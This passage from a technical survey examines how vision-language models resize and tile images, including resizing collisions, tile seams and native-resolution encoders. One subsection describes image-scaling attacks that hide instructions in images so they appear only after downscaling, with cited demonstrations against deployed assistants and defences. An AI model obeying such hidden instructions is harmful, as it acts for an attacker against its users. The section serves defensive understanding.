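Cakiroglu and colleagues used such patterns to construct their pairs of images, which have opposite correct answers but identical prepared versions. The 50% limit on any model's average accuracy over such a pair holds if the model has no other access to the original picture and the question is worded the same for both images. If a fraction κ of the pairs in a larger collection collide in this way, no model's average accuracy can exceed 1 − κ/2, so the limit is 90% when one pair in five collides.

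They also prove that every shrinking filter of the kind these libraries use cancels some pattern of whole numbers, provided the image is wide enough. The filter turns many columns into fewer, so some different inputs must give the same output. Because the libraries store the weights as whole numbers, some of those inputs differ by a pattern of whole numbers. But a pixel can change by at most 255, and many of the patterns need larger changes. For bicubic at r = 1.5, any such pattern away from the image's edges would have to change some pixel by more than five billion.

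The next table gives the largest pixel change in a pattern that each filter cancels. "None" means the researchers proved that no pattern of the type they use fits within the limit.

| Filter | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 3.01 | r = 4 | r = 6 | r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Not settled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicubic | None | 3 | 13 | None | 5 | 2 | 2 |
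| Lanczos | None | None | None | None | Not settled | 35 | 16 |

A further check covered 20 combinations of a published model's bicubic resizing with particular image sizes. Collisions were possible in 17, all with whole-number shrink factors of 2, 3, 4 or 6. The other three had factors of 1.5 or 2.5. Four of the 20 used sizes that the model's software would not produce by default, so the count is a better guide to the arithmetic of resizing than to everyday use.

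To test the construction, the researchers made 45 pairs of images, with two bands in one image and three in the other. They made 15 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL, 10 for LLaVA-1.5 and 20 for VisualPRM, a model that checks steps of reasoning. VisualPRM was the hardest case because it receives nine tiles and a thumbnail, so the pattern had to vanish at both r = 2 and r = 6. In all 45 pairs, the two images were identical after preprocessing, which the researchers checked by comparing hashes of everything the preprocessing software produced. The models' internal scores for the answer were also exactly equal for both images in the 18 pairs where these scores could be compared.

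None of the 147 control attempts produced a collision. In 45, the pattern had the same strength and position but was not one the filter cancels. In another 30, the images stayed at full size. In the last 72, the patterns were calculated with ordinary decimals and then rounded to whole pixel values, and about 1% of the prepared values still differed. Near-cancellation is therefore much easier to achieve than exact cancellation.

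Collisions like these are unlikely to arise by chance. None of the 200 benchmark images the researchers examined had an original size that gave a whole-number shrink factor. They resized all 200 to 896 by 896 pixels so that the model's software would halve them, and then tried to add marks. Many areas were too dark or too bright to take the pattern without pixel values going below 0 or above 255. At the strength used in the main test, 48 images produced a collision, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8 of these. Saving a finished image as a JPEG can also break the collision, because it alters the pixel values.

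Cakiroglu and colleagues built the pairs to test systems that decide when a model should look again, and they do not measure how many natural errors come from lost evidence. In ordinary photographs, detail usually fades gradually as r rises.

### Images that look different once shrunk

In an image-scaling attack, a person sees one image at full size, and the model receives a different one after resizing. This is roughly the reverse of an exact collision, which changes the full-size image but not the resized one. Xiao, Chen, Shen and colleagues described such attacks in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), and Quiring and colleagues (2020) traced them to the way filtering and sampling interact. A filter without anti-aliasing uses only a small share of a large image's pixels, and these need not resemble the image as a whole. Lohn warned in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) that the default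 settings of some common computer-vision systems were vulnerable.

Early attacks targeted image classifiers. With a multimodal model, an attacker can hide written instructions that the model may follow as if the user had typed them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this on deployed products, including Google Assistant, several ways of using Google's Gemini models, and the agent service Genspark. The company first had to work out how each product resized images, since an attack designed for one filter or library may fail on another.

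Attack success rates vary widely. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports 84.5% for an attack that adapts to the model's responses and 32.1% for fixed attacks. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested images whose hidden text models could not read at 512 by 512 pixels but could read after heavy shrinking. This attack succeeded 58.75% of the time across four commercial models. In a separate test of different sizes, success fell from 17.7% when the shrunken image measured 128 pixels on a side to 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. Web-browsing agents acted on the hidden text in only about 4% of cases. The two papers tested different attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the second paper's results suggest that its form of the attack poses little danger at the input sizes most encoders use.

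One defence is area scaling, which averages all the old pixels that a new pixel covers. Quiring and colleagues found that it resists image-scaling attacks because an attacker can no longer hide content in a few heavily weighted pixels. It gives no protection against exact collisions, though. At whole-number shrink factors it is the same as Pillow's box filter, which cancels simple patterns at every such factor that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested. Choosing the resized dimensions at random helps with a bicubic filter because it moves the shrink factor, r, away from whole numbers, but a bilinear filter still cancels a pattern at r = 3.01.

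Leaving the image at its original size avoids both problems, as long as the image fits the token limit. For larger images, a service can show the user the shrunken copy that the model will receive, which would make hidden writing visible. An exact collision would be harder to notice, because the copy looks like an ordinary picture and the user would have to compare it with the original to see that something is missing.

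## Cutting large images into tiles

Tiling preserves more of a large image's detail than shrinking the whole picture to one fixed size, but a small change in the image's size can move every cut between tiles.

### How the software chooses a grid

OpenGVLab's *InternVL2_5-78B*, the page for one of the InternVL models, includes the code for tiling. With tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and a limit of 12, it works as follows:

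1. The software lists every grid of 1 to 12 tiles. There are 35 of them.
2. It divides the image's width by its height and picks the grid whose ratio of columns to rows is closest.
3. Grids of the same shape, such as 2 by 1 and 4 by 2 (columns first), tie. The software takes the larger one only if the image has more than half as many pixels as that grid.
4. It resizes the image to fill the grid exactly, stretching it if the shapes differ.
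5. It cuts the result into tiles, row by row. If there is more than one tile, it adds a thumbnail by squeezing the whole image into a single 448-pixel square.
6. The encoder processes each piece separately, and the connector merges every four patches into one token. The language model receives all the tokens in one sequence, with the thumbnail's last.

With 14-pixel patches, each tile becomes 256 tokens. Developers still use this method. *LocateAnything3D* (2025) describes a model that locates objects in three dimensions and uses the same tile size and limit, with a similar preference for the closest shape.

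An image 1,600 pixels wide and 910 high has a width-to-height ratio of 1.758, which is slightly closer to 2:1 than to 3:2. Both a 2-by-1 and a 4-by-2 grid have a 2:1 ratio. The software uses the larger one because the image's 1,456,000 pixels are more than half of the 1,605,632 in that grid. An image ten pixels taller is closer to 3:2, so the software uses a 3-by-2 grid, the only one with that ratio that fits within 12 tiles.

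| | 1,600 × 910 image | 1,600 × 920 image |
|---|---|---|
| Width divided by height | 1.758 | 1.739 |
| Distance from 2:1 | 0.242 | 0.261 |
| Distance from 3:2 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
| Grid | 4 × 2 | 3 × 2 |
| Size after resizing | 1,792 × 896 | 1,344 × 896 |
| Change in proportions | 14% wider | 14% narrower |
| Vertical seams (original columns) | 400, 800, 1,200 | 533, 1,067 |
| Horizontal seam (original row) | 455 | 460 |
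| Visual tokens, with thumbnail | 2,304 | 1,792 |

The switch happens between 914 and 915 rows, where the aspect ratio passes 1.75, halfway between the two shapes. A word 80 pixels wide in the original is 90 pixels wide in the first image's tiles and 67 in the second's. The taller image has more pixels but gets fewer tokens. Trimming a few rows from a screenshot could therefore change a model's answer even if those rows held nothing relevant.

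Other developers pad the image instead of stretching it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MM1.5*, describe a family of models from Apple. If any allowed grid can hold the image at full size, their software enlarges the image to fit and picks the grid that leaves the least padding. If none can, it picks the grid that loses the least resolution. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, present models from the Allen Institute for AI whose software picks the grid that enlarges the image least, or, for very large images, shrinks it least. MM1.5 and Molmo use other tile sizes, but applying all three rules to 448-pixel tiles with a limit of 12 shows how they differ:

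| Image | InternVL's rule | MM1.5's rule | Molmo's rule, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 × 910 | 4 × 2 | 4 × 3 | 4 × 3 |
| 1,600 × 920 | 3 × 2 | 4 × 3 | 4 × 3 |
| 640 × 480 | 4 × 3 | 4 × 3 | 2 × 2 |
| A4 scan, 2,480 × 3,508 | 2 × 3 | 3 × 4 | 3 × 4 |

The two padding rules treat the first two images the same way, but they leave about a quarter of the grid blank and switch grids at other sizes.

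The 640-by-480 image shows how tiling can enlarge a small image. InternVL's rule uses image size only to break ties between grids. Only one allowed grid has the image's exact 4:3 shape, so the rule selects that grid regardless of the image's size. The software then enlarges the image 2.8 times in each direction and produces 3,328 tokens, more than for the 1,600-by-910 image, which has nearly five times as many pixels. A 480-by-480 image stays in one tile because several grids are square, so the rule uses size to choose between them. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), which compares tiling with native resolution, also reports that its tiling rule sometimes greatly enlarges small images.

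On the A4 scan, InternVL's rule uses only six of the 12 tiles it is allowed, because the page's aspect ratio is slightly closer to 2:3 than to 3:4. Capitals in 10-point type are then 11 pixels high, compared with 15 under the other two rules and 2.8 in LLaVA-1.5. All three tiling rules keep capitals well above the roughly 5 pixels that most current models need to read clean print.

Adapting the grid to the image improves how well a model reads text in images. In *LLaVA-UHD*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) let tiles vary in shape and choose the grid that keeps them closest to the encoder's usual square. With the same connector, this method scored 66.9% on TextVQA, compared with 66.1% for a fixed two-by-two grid. When they doubled each image's longer side with padding, the gap widened, with scores of 63.9% and 58.5%.

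Padding can also cause wrong answers. Xu and colleagues drew coloured rectangles surrounded by the exact grey that LLaVA-1.5 uses for padding, and asked the model for the colour of the area at one edge of the picture. In 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the edge and the rectangle's shape, it gave the rectangle's colour instead of grey. Molmo avoids this ambiguity by adding a learned signal to each patch vector, marking whether the patch contains no padding, some padding or only padding.

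### What happens at the seams

The encoder computes each patch's vector using only patches in the same tile. If a seam runs through a letter "m", the encoder processes the patches holding its left half without the right half. The language model receives both halves, but their tokens are far apart. Tokens run row by row within each tile, so two neighbouring tokens on either side of a vertical seam are 241 places apart in InternVL's sequence, whereas within a tile they would be adjacent.

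Tile seams often cut through words and objects. A 100-pixel-wide word placed at random in the 1,600-by-910 image has about a 20% chance of crossing one of the three vertical seams. The chance is about 13% in the 1,600-by-920 image, which has two vertical seams. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) found that a two-by-two split without overlap cut through 9% to 19% of the objects in their test images, which included architectural drawings and photographs.

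*Mini-Monkey* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting errors the semantic sawtooth effect. For example, a seam can split the word "breakdown" into "break" and "down", which have different meanings. On one of the paper's test images, a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model answered wrongly because a seam had split the words it needed, but a 26-billion-parameter version answered correctly.

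Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *HiRes-LLaVA*, measured the effect on simple artificial images. They placed objects, words, numbers and shapes at nine positions on a blank background, then asked multiple-choice questions about what was there, where it was and how many there were. Each image was exactly twice the width and height of the encoder's input, so it divided into four tiles without resizing. Four positions lay inside a tile and five across a seam. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

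| Model | Inside a tile | Across a seam |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 66.2 | 58.2 |
| Monkey | 63.2 | 57.4 |
| XComposer | 68.0 | 59.2 |
| HiRes-LLaVA, 224-pixel tiles | 66.5 | 62.0 |
| HiRes-LLaVA, 336-pixel tiles | 65.5 | 61.0 |

The first three models lost between 6 and 9 points at the seams. HiRes-LLaVA, which the same researchers designed to reduce the problem, still lost 4.5. Some of this loss may not be due to the seams, because the seam positions are also nearest the middle of the image, and the test included no untiled model for comparison.

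The researchers also give examples from real documents. Monkey read "1.14" as "1.4" when a seam ran through the number. In another image, every digit was legible, but the years and percentages fell in different tiles, and LLaVA-NeXT gave the 2017 percentage as the answer for 2014.

Overlapping tiles can also cause double counting. In March 2024, Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time. According to OpenAI's documentation, the high-resolution mode cut images into 512-pixel squares and added an overview. The researchers drew four shapes, moved them around the image, and asked GPT-4V 15 times per image how many shapes there were. It answered four 66.1% of the time, three or five 26.8% of the time, eight 5.2% of the time and sixteen 1.9% of the time. The average answer was highest when the shapes were in the centre and most accurate when they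 were in the corners.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the tiles overlapped when an image's size was not a multiple of 512. Shapes where two tiles overlapped would appear twice, and shapes where four overlapped would appear four times. In a second experiment, they changed only the image's size. Most answers were correct when the image was too small to be tiled. Once it was large enough, the most common answer became 12, perhaps because the model counted parts of circles. At still larger sizes, the answers were a mixture of 9, 12 and 16.

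The jumps as image size changed are good evidence that image preparation affected the answers, but the overlap was inferred without seeing inside the system. Overlap could explain at most the 7% of answers that were doubled or quadrupled. Ordinary miscounts were more common, and the researchers could not explain all the patterns.

The thumbnail may also conflict with the tiles. In InternVL's version of the 1,600-by-910 image, the tiles make everything 14% too wide and the thumbnail makes everything 43% too narrow. A round clock becomes a wide oval in the tiles and a tall oval in the thumbnail, and the model has to learn that both are the same clock. Small print may be legible in a tile but an unreadable grey blur in the thumbnail. Direct measurements of how often the two views lead to conflicting answers are hard to find.

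### Why tiling does not guarantee better reading

In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (December 2025), Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish rebuilt the method used in Monkey, an early tiling model. They trained five versions of a model that differed only in how they cut the image and whether they added a thumbnail. The tiles did not overlap, and the encoder could not exchange information between them. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

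| Input | ScienceQA | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 71.3 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 28.3 | 58.4 | 78.6 |
| 2 × 2 tiles | 73.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 81.9 |
| 2 × 2 tiles and thumbnail | 78.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 30.6 | 81.5 |
| 3 × 3 tiles | 66.1 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| 3 × 3 tiles and thumbnail | 80.2 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 77.0 |

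Scores on ScienceQA, which asks school science questions, rose by nearly nine points with nine tiles and a thumbnail. TextVQA scores fell in every tiled version, and scores on LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, fell by about half or more. Adding the thumbnail improved scores in almost every case. With nine tiles, it raised the score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, from 33.0 to 77.0.

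The TextVQA result cannot be due to lost detail, because the versions with a thumbnail received the same shrunken picture as the untiled model, plus sharper tiles, and still scored three points lower. The language model received the text at least as clearly as before but used it less well. These scores do not fit the paper's conclusion that small text was among the things that benefited most. The ScienceQA gain is also weak evidence about fine detail, because Zhang, Gao and colleagues class ScienceQA as a test of knowledge, and their knowledge scores hardly changed with resolution.

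Other researchers have found that tiling makes models much better at reading text in images. In MM1.5's experiments, replacing a single image with four tiles and an overview raised the average on text-heavy tests from 49.4 to 57.7. Deitke and colleagues report an average of 62.8 over 11 tests with a single shrunken image and 75.7 with many tiles. LLaVA-UHD scored 6.4 points higher on TextVQA than LLaVA-1.5, the model it was built on. The December 2025 experiments used a small encoder, joined the tiles' tokens without marking their positions, and trained only part of the language model's weights. Any of these could explain why their results differ from the others. Chance could also have contributed, because each setting had only one trained model.

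A model needs training on the way its images will be cut. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained a model on images cut into exactly four tiles, then allowed anywhere from one to nine. The score for locating objects fell from 74.0 to 24.5. They explain that the change disrupted the conversion of positions within a tile into positions in the whole image. When the minimum stayed at four and only the maximum rose, the score did not fall. A model trained with one to nine tiles scored 71.5, so that setting can work. Molmo had a milder version of the same problem. Testing it with 36 tiles after training with 12 raised its average score from 74.9 to 76.9, but it often pointed and counted less well when the training and testing tile counts differed.

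More tiles do not always improve accuracy. Huang, Liu and colleagues increased the number of tiles in a small InternVL model from 18 to 48. Its TextVQA score stayed between 74.0 and 74.4, and its score on OCRBench, a reading test marked out of 1,000, fell from 782 to 767. The number of tokens can limit the benefit of higher resolution. In MM1.5's tests, a version that used 810 tokens for 4.1 million pixels scored 58.3 on text-heavy tasks, about the same as a version that used 720 tokens for 1.8 million pixels (58.6). With 1,440 tokens, the first version scored 59.8.

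Another limit is how much the model has to search at once. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to find every instance of a given symbol on 14 large architectural drawings. When they packed eight tiles into each request without changing the size of the symbols, the share of symbols it found fell from 77% to 47%. The median packed request contained only four symbols to report. The task was finding symbols rather than reading, but a model that cuts images into tiles also has to search all of them in a single input.

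### Repairing the seams

**Overlap.** If neighbouring tiles overlap, an object cut by one tile's edge may be whole in the next. In Molmo, tiles overlap by four patches, or 56 pixels. The encoder uses the shared strip as context, and the software then discards the duplicate vectors, so the language model receives each part of the picture once, not counting the thumbnail. Overlap raised the average score on 11 tests from 75.7 to 76.9, a gain of 1.2 points, compared with 12.9 from tiling itself. It lowers the resolution available from a given number of tiles, but extra tiles can make up for this.

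Keeping the duplicates had the opposite effect in Mini-Monkey's experiments, where plain overlapping tiles lowered the small InternVL model's TextVQA score from 73.4 to 70.6 and its OCRBench score from 784 to 758. Huang, Liu and colleagues blame the repeated content, which they say may lead a model to report things that are not there. GPT-4V's doubled counts would fit that explanation.

Shi and colleagues prove that splitting an image and sending the pieces in separate requests cannot lower the expected share of objects found, provided that neighbouring pieces overlap by at least one object and no piece shows the objects smaller than the whole image did. They also discard duplicates by ignoring any answer that lies outside a piece's own central area. The proof assumes that a model never does worse when an object gets more tokens or when there is less to search. This assumption held in their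 standard tests but failed when they sent OpenAI models larger images.

Mini-Monkey cuts the image twice, once into more than nine tiles and once into three to eight, with different numbers of rows and columns so that the seams fall in different places. A word cut in one version is then likely to be whole in the other. Without retraining, this raised the small InternVL model's TextVQA score from 73.4 to 75.2 and its OCRBench score from 784 to 800. Further training with both grids raised the scores to 76.0 and 806, while the same training without the second grid had almost no effect. Using more tiles alone never raised the TextVQA score above 74.4, so the gain came from where the cuts fell. Four other models, including one with 8 billion parameters, gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points on TextVQA, so seams are not only a problem for the smallest models.

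**Attention across tiles.** HiRes-LLaVA reconnects the tiles inside the encoder. In four of the encoder's later layers, an added module puts the tiles' vectors back in their places in the full picture. It mixes each vector with its immediate neighbours and passes information between distant parts of a smaller copy, then divides the result into tiles again. Attention between all the patches at full resolution would take far more computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches.

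The module, which passes information between tiles, raised the average over four tests of reading in photographs, charts and documents from 52.9 to 53.6. Adding learned separators between the tiles raised it further, to 55.4. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, the module alone lowered the score from 58.0 to 57.6, and adding the separators raised it to 59.7. In this experiment, marking the boundaries between tiles for the language model helped more than passing information between them.

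**Position markers.** *UReader* (2023) was an early model to add a learned signal for each tile's row and column. LLaVA-UHD puts a comma between tiles in a row and a line break between rows. Removing these marks seems to have lowered scores by 0.7 points on TextVQA and 1.9 on a test of general questions about photographs, judging by the amount of computation listed for each version. *NVLM* (2024), on models from NVIDIA, compares several kinds of text tag placed with each tile. All of them clearly beat using no tags, and simple numbering generally did best.

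Zhang, Gao and colleagues found much less benefit from markers. Their model averaged 62.5 over all their tests both without markers and with separators, and 62.4 with row and column numbers. But separators raised the DocVQA score from 73.2 to 74.3, and the numbers raised the score for locating objects from 74.0 to 74.8. Every image in this comparison had four tiles, which allow only three layouts, so a model could probably work out the arrangement more easily than it could with 12 tiles.

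The thumbnail's position mattered about as much. Moving it from before the tiles to after them raised MM1.5's average from 62.5 to 62.8. Tokens in the language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so a thumbnail at the end can incorporate detail from every tile.

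## Native-resolution encoders and their limits

A native-resolution encoder processes the whole image in one piece, so there are no tile seams. Developers had to solve two problems to build such encoders: chips run an encoder most efficiently on batches of same-shaped images, and a standard encoder learns patch positions for only one grid.

### How an encoder accepts images of any size

*Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems with NaViT, a vision transformer from Google DeepMind that packs patches from several images into one sequence of fixed length. With 16-pixel patches, a 320-by-320 image has 400 patches, a 512-by-256 image has 512, and a 160-by-160 image has 100. Together they fill 1,012 places in a sequence of 1,024, and blank tokens fill the other 12. In NaViT's training, blank tokens typically made up less than 2% of a sequence. A mask blocks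 attention between patches from different images, so one image can't influence another.

The second problem was how to represent each patch's position. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 576 learned position vectors, one for each cell of its 24-by-24 grid, so it has none for a 25th column. Pix2Struct, an earlier model for documents and charts, learned a vector for every combination of row and column up to a limit, but its training images had to cover every combination. NaViT learns one vector for each row and one for each column, and adds the two. A 64-by-64 grid therefore needs 128 vectors instead of 4,096, and a patch can have a usable position even if no training image had a patch in that place. This method was more accurate than both alternatives across a range of image sizes.

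Qwen2-VL represents patch positions with rotary position encoding. During attention, the encoder rotates pairs of numbers in each patch's vector by angles proportional to the patch's row and column. If a pair rotates by an angle θ for each column, the rotations for patches in columns x₁ and x₂ differ by θ(x₁ − x₂), however wide the image is. The calculation works for any grid, but the model may still do badly at distances that were rare in training.

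NaViT's training also varied the number of pixels per image while keeping each image's proportions. With the same computing budget, models trained on a mixture of sizes matched or beat models trained at a single size, even when tested at that size. NaViT's calibration error, the gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right, stayed between 0.045 and 0.047 as the number of patches per image rose from 128 to 1,024. These were tests of image classification, without a language model.

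Developers can also adapt a fixed-size encoder to accept images at native resolution. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a native-resolution encoder based on a SigLIP model built for 384×384-pixel images. The report argues that tiling can disrupt an image's overall structure and repeat computation.

### Counting the tokens

*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes the merging of patches as an information bottleneck, but one that models need for efficiency. With u for the side of a merged patch in pixels, the token formula for an image of height H and width W shortens to

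N = (H × W) / u²

In Qwen2-VL, u is 2 × 14 = 28 pixels, and in Qwen3-VL it is 2 × 16 = 32. Both sides of the image must be multiples of u, so the software first rounds each side to the nearest multiple.

Qwen3-VL resizes the 1,600-by-910 image from the tiling examples to 1,600 by 896, because it rounds each side to a whole number of 32-pixel units. The width is exactly 50 units, and the height rounds from 28.4 units to 28. The encoder processes 100 × 56 = 5,600 patches, and the connector merges them into 50 × 28 = 1,400 tokens. If the image is ten pixel rows taller, the height rounds to 29 units and the total rises to 1,450 tokens. Rounding changes the height by less than 2% in both cases. Under InternVL's tiling rule, adding the same ten rows removed 512 tokens.

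### The minimum and maximum settings

Qwen's software also checks the total number of pixels against a minimum and a maximum, and rescales images outside that range without warning. If the total is above the maximum, it divides both sides by √(HW/maximum) and rounds them down to multiples of u. If the total is below the minimum, it multiplies both sides by √(minimum/HW) and rounds them up to multiples of u. For images within the range, it only does the usual rounding.

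Testing toolkits often override a model's own limits. The table compares the limits in the settings files released with Qwen models and in 2025 versions of two widely used toolkits, VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval. The last column gives the height of 10-point capitals on the A4 scan after resizing.

| Settings | Minimum pixels | Maximum pixels | Most tokens | Height of capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL | 3,136 | 12,845,056 | 16,384 | 29 pixels |
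| Qwen3-VL | 65,536 | 16,777,216 | 16,384 | 29 pixels |
| VLMEvalKit, for Qwen2-VL | 1,003,520 | 12,845,056 | 16,384 | 29 pixels |
| lmms-eval, for Qwen2.5-VL | 200,704 | 1,605,632 | 2,048 | 12 pixels |

The lmms-eval maximum is an eighth of the model's own, so it makes a very large image about 2.8 times smaller in each direction. VLMEvalKit's high minimum enlarges small images, taking a 640-by-480 picture from 391 tokens to 1,302. Two researchers can therefore test the same "native-resolution" model on the same files but give it images of quite different sizes.

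Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Native Visual Understanding*, measured how much a lower maximum image size reduces test scores. Their model, NativeRes-LLaVA, joins Qwen2-VL's encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model. They compared a version that resized every image to about the area of a 378 × 378 pixel square with versions that kept images at their original size up to a larger limit. The test scores below are percentages. The third column applies each limit to the A4 scan and is not from their experiment.

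| Area limit | Most tokens | Capitals on A4 scan | DocVQA | InfographicVQA | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 378 × 378 | About 182 | 3.7 pixels | 57.7 | 30.0 | 59.8 | 87.0 |
| 728 × 728 | 676 | 7.2 pixels | 80.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 | 87.7 |
| 1,792 × 1,792 | 4,096 | 18 pixels | 89.7 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 87.7 |

DocVQA scores rose by 22.5 points between the two lower limits. Capitals on a page like the A4 scan pass the 5 or so pixels that most current models need in the same range, though the match is only rough because DocVQA documents vary in size and print. InfographicVQA, which asks about posters full of small text and charts, improved most at the highest limit. POPE scores hardly changed, since a model can usually tell whether a picture contains a dog without seeing fine detail. A test like POPE can therefore make a model look robust to shrinking even when its reading accuracy has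 fallen sharply.

### The Qwen models up to 2026

The first Qwen-VL, in 2023, resized every image to a fixed size. Qwen2-VL, in 2024, was the first in the family to process images at native resolution. Qwen2.5-VL kept native resolution but restricted attention in most encoder layers to small windows, which saves computation. Qwen3-VL has larger patches and accepts about 256,000 tokens of text and images at once, enough for 16 images of the maximum size.

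Alibaba released the first two Qwen3.5 models in February 2026. Both accept images (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.5*). Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* calls the open-weight one a "native vision-language model", but "native" here refers to combining vision and language in one model, not to image size.

The newest open model in the family, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out in December 2026. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), it takes text, images and video, accepts more than a million tokens, and uses forms of attention that need less memory for long sequences. A million tokens would hold about 60 images at Qwen3-VL's maximum size. Compute now limits the size of a single picture more than space in the language model's input does.

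### Native resolution against tiling

Comparing finished models reveals little about tiling because they also differ in training data and language model. Niu and colleagues trained a tiled model and a native-resolution model with the same encoder, language model and data. Both had a maximum image size of 728 by 728 pixels. The scores are percentages, except for OCRBench, which is scored out of 1,000.

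| Test | Tiled | Native |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| OCRBench | 666 | 685 |
| DocVQA | 77.5 | 80.2 |
| ChartQA | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| InfographicVQA | 36.7 | 41.5 |
| HR-Bench | 55.1 | 51.4 |
| RC-Bench | 47.9 | 53.6 |

The native model did better on every test except HR-Bench, which uses very large images. The HR-Bench result may not be reliable, because with a smaller training set the native model scored 8.5 points higher on it. The comparison also favours native resolution somewhat, because Qwen2-VL's encoder had learned from whole images rather than tiles.

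RC-Bench, the researchers' own benchmark, has 1,750 images spread evenly over seven ranges of size and five of shape, with questions mostly about text in the pictures. The researchers measure a model's consistency by calculating its accuracy for each size range, then dividing the standard deviation of those figures by their mean. They do the same for shape. A lower result means that accuracy depends less on the image's dimensions. The variation with size was 23.5% for the tiled model and 19.1% for the native one, and the variation with shape was 25.0% and 16.8%. Raising the native model's limit to 1,792 by 1,792 reduced its variation with size to 13.4% and with shape to 7.2%, so the limit mattered at least as much as the choice between tiles and native resolution.

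The native model was much worse than the tiled model in only one of the 35 combinations of size and shape. It scored 29 points lower on images of ordinary proportions with an area between 100 × 100 and 384 × 384 pixels. This may be because a tiled model scales a small picture up to fill the encoder's input, while a native model leaves it small and gives it few tokens. Niu and colleagues suggest instead that these images closely match the fixed size on which encoders train, but that explanation fits poorly because the encoder in both models had trained on images of many sizes.

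*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL*, from November 2025, includes an experiment that tests the effect of enlargement. NVIDIA's model normally uses 512-pixel tiles, with up to 12 per image plus a thumbnail, and InternVL's rule for choosing the grid. The company trained three versions on the same data. They would treat a 640-by-480 image as follows:

| Version | Size after resizing | What the encoder receives | Visual tokens |
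|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled | 2,048 × 1,536 | 12 tiles and a thumbnail | 3,328 |
| Native | 640 × 480 | The whole image | 300 |
| Size-matched | 2,048 × 1,536 | The whole image | 3,072 |

The size-matched version resizes each image exactly as the tiling rule would. It differs from the native version only in the image's size and proportions. The tiled version also cuts the image, adds a thumbnail and uses a different method to merge patches in the connector. The next table gives the results in per cent.

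| Test | Tiled | Native | Size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 87.1 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| ChartQA | 89.8 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| DocVQA | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| InfographicVQA | 80.2 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 56.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 69.7 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| OCRBench | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| OCRBench-V2, Chinese | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.7 |
| OCRBench-V2, English | 61.4 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
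| TextVQA | 85.6 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Average | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

The native version beat the tiled one on four of the ten tests and came within a point on three more. It trailed by 1.7 points on OCRBench, but its score there rose by 2.5 points when its images were matched in size to the tiled version's. The tiled version's advantage on that test therefore probably came from enlarging small images. AI2D, ChartQA and TextVQA showed the same pattern. This fits the digit experiments of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in which enlargement alone helped most models.

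On the English part of OCRBench-V2, the native version scored 3.8 points below the tiled one. Matching the image size made no difference, so size doesn't explain the gap. The cause must be another difference between the versions, such as the thumbnail or the method of merging patches, or chance. NVIDIA did not identify it. A general weakness in reading text is unlikely, because the native version scored 4.8 points above the tiled one on the Chinese part of the same benchmark. Matching the size lowered the score on the Chinese part and on InfographicVQA. The tiling rule also shrinks or stretches some images, which may have done more harm than good on these two tests.

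NVIDIA trained each version once and reported whichever of its last ten checkpoints had the highest average score on these same tests. Differences of a few tenths of a point in that average are too small to rank the designs. The model NVIDIA released uses tiling.

### Where native resolution still fails

When an image exceeds the token limit, everything in it shrinks. For example, a screenshot of a web page 1,440 pixels wide, with capitals 10 pixels high, stays at full size under the lmms-eval maximum until it is about 1,115 rows tall. At four times that height the capitals are 5 pixels high, and at 10,000 rows they are just over 3. Although the text shrinks gradually, accuracy can fall suddenly, because models go from reading most characters to reading few of them as character height drops by several pixels. Including more of the bottom of the page can therefore make a paragraph at the top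 unreadable. Under Qwen3-VL's own maximum, shrinking starts at about 11,650 rows.

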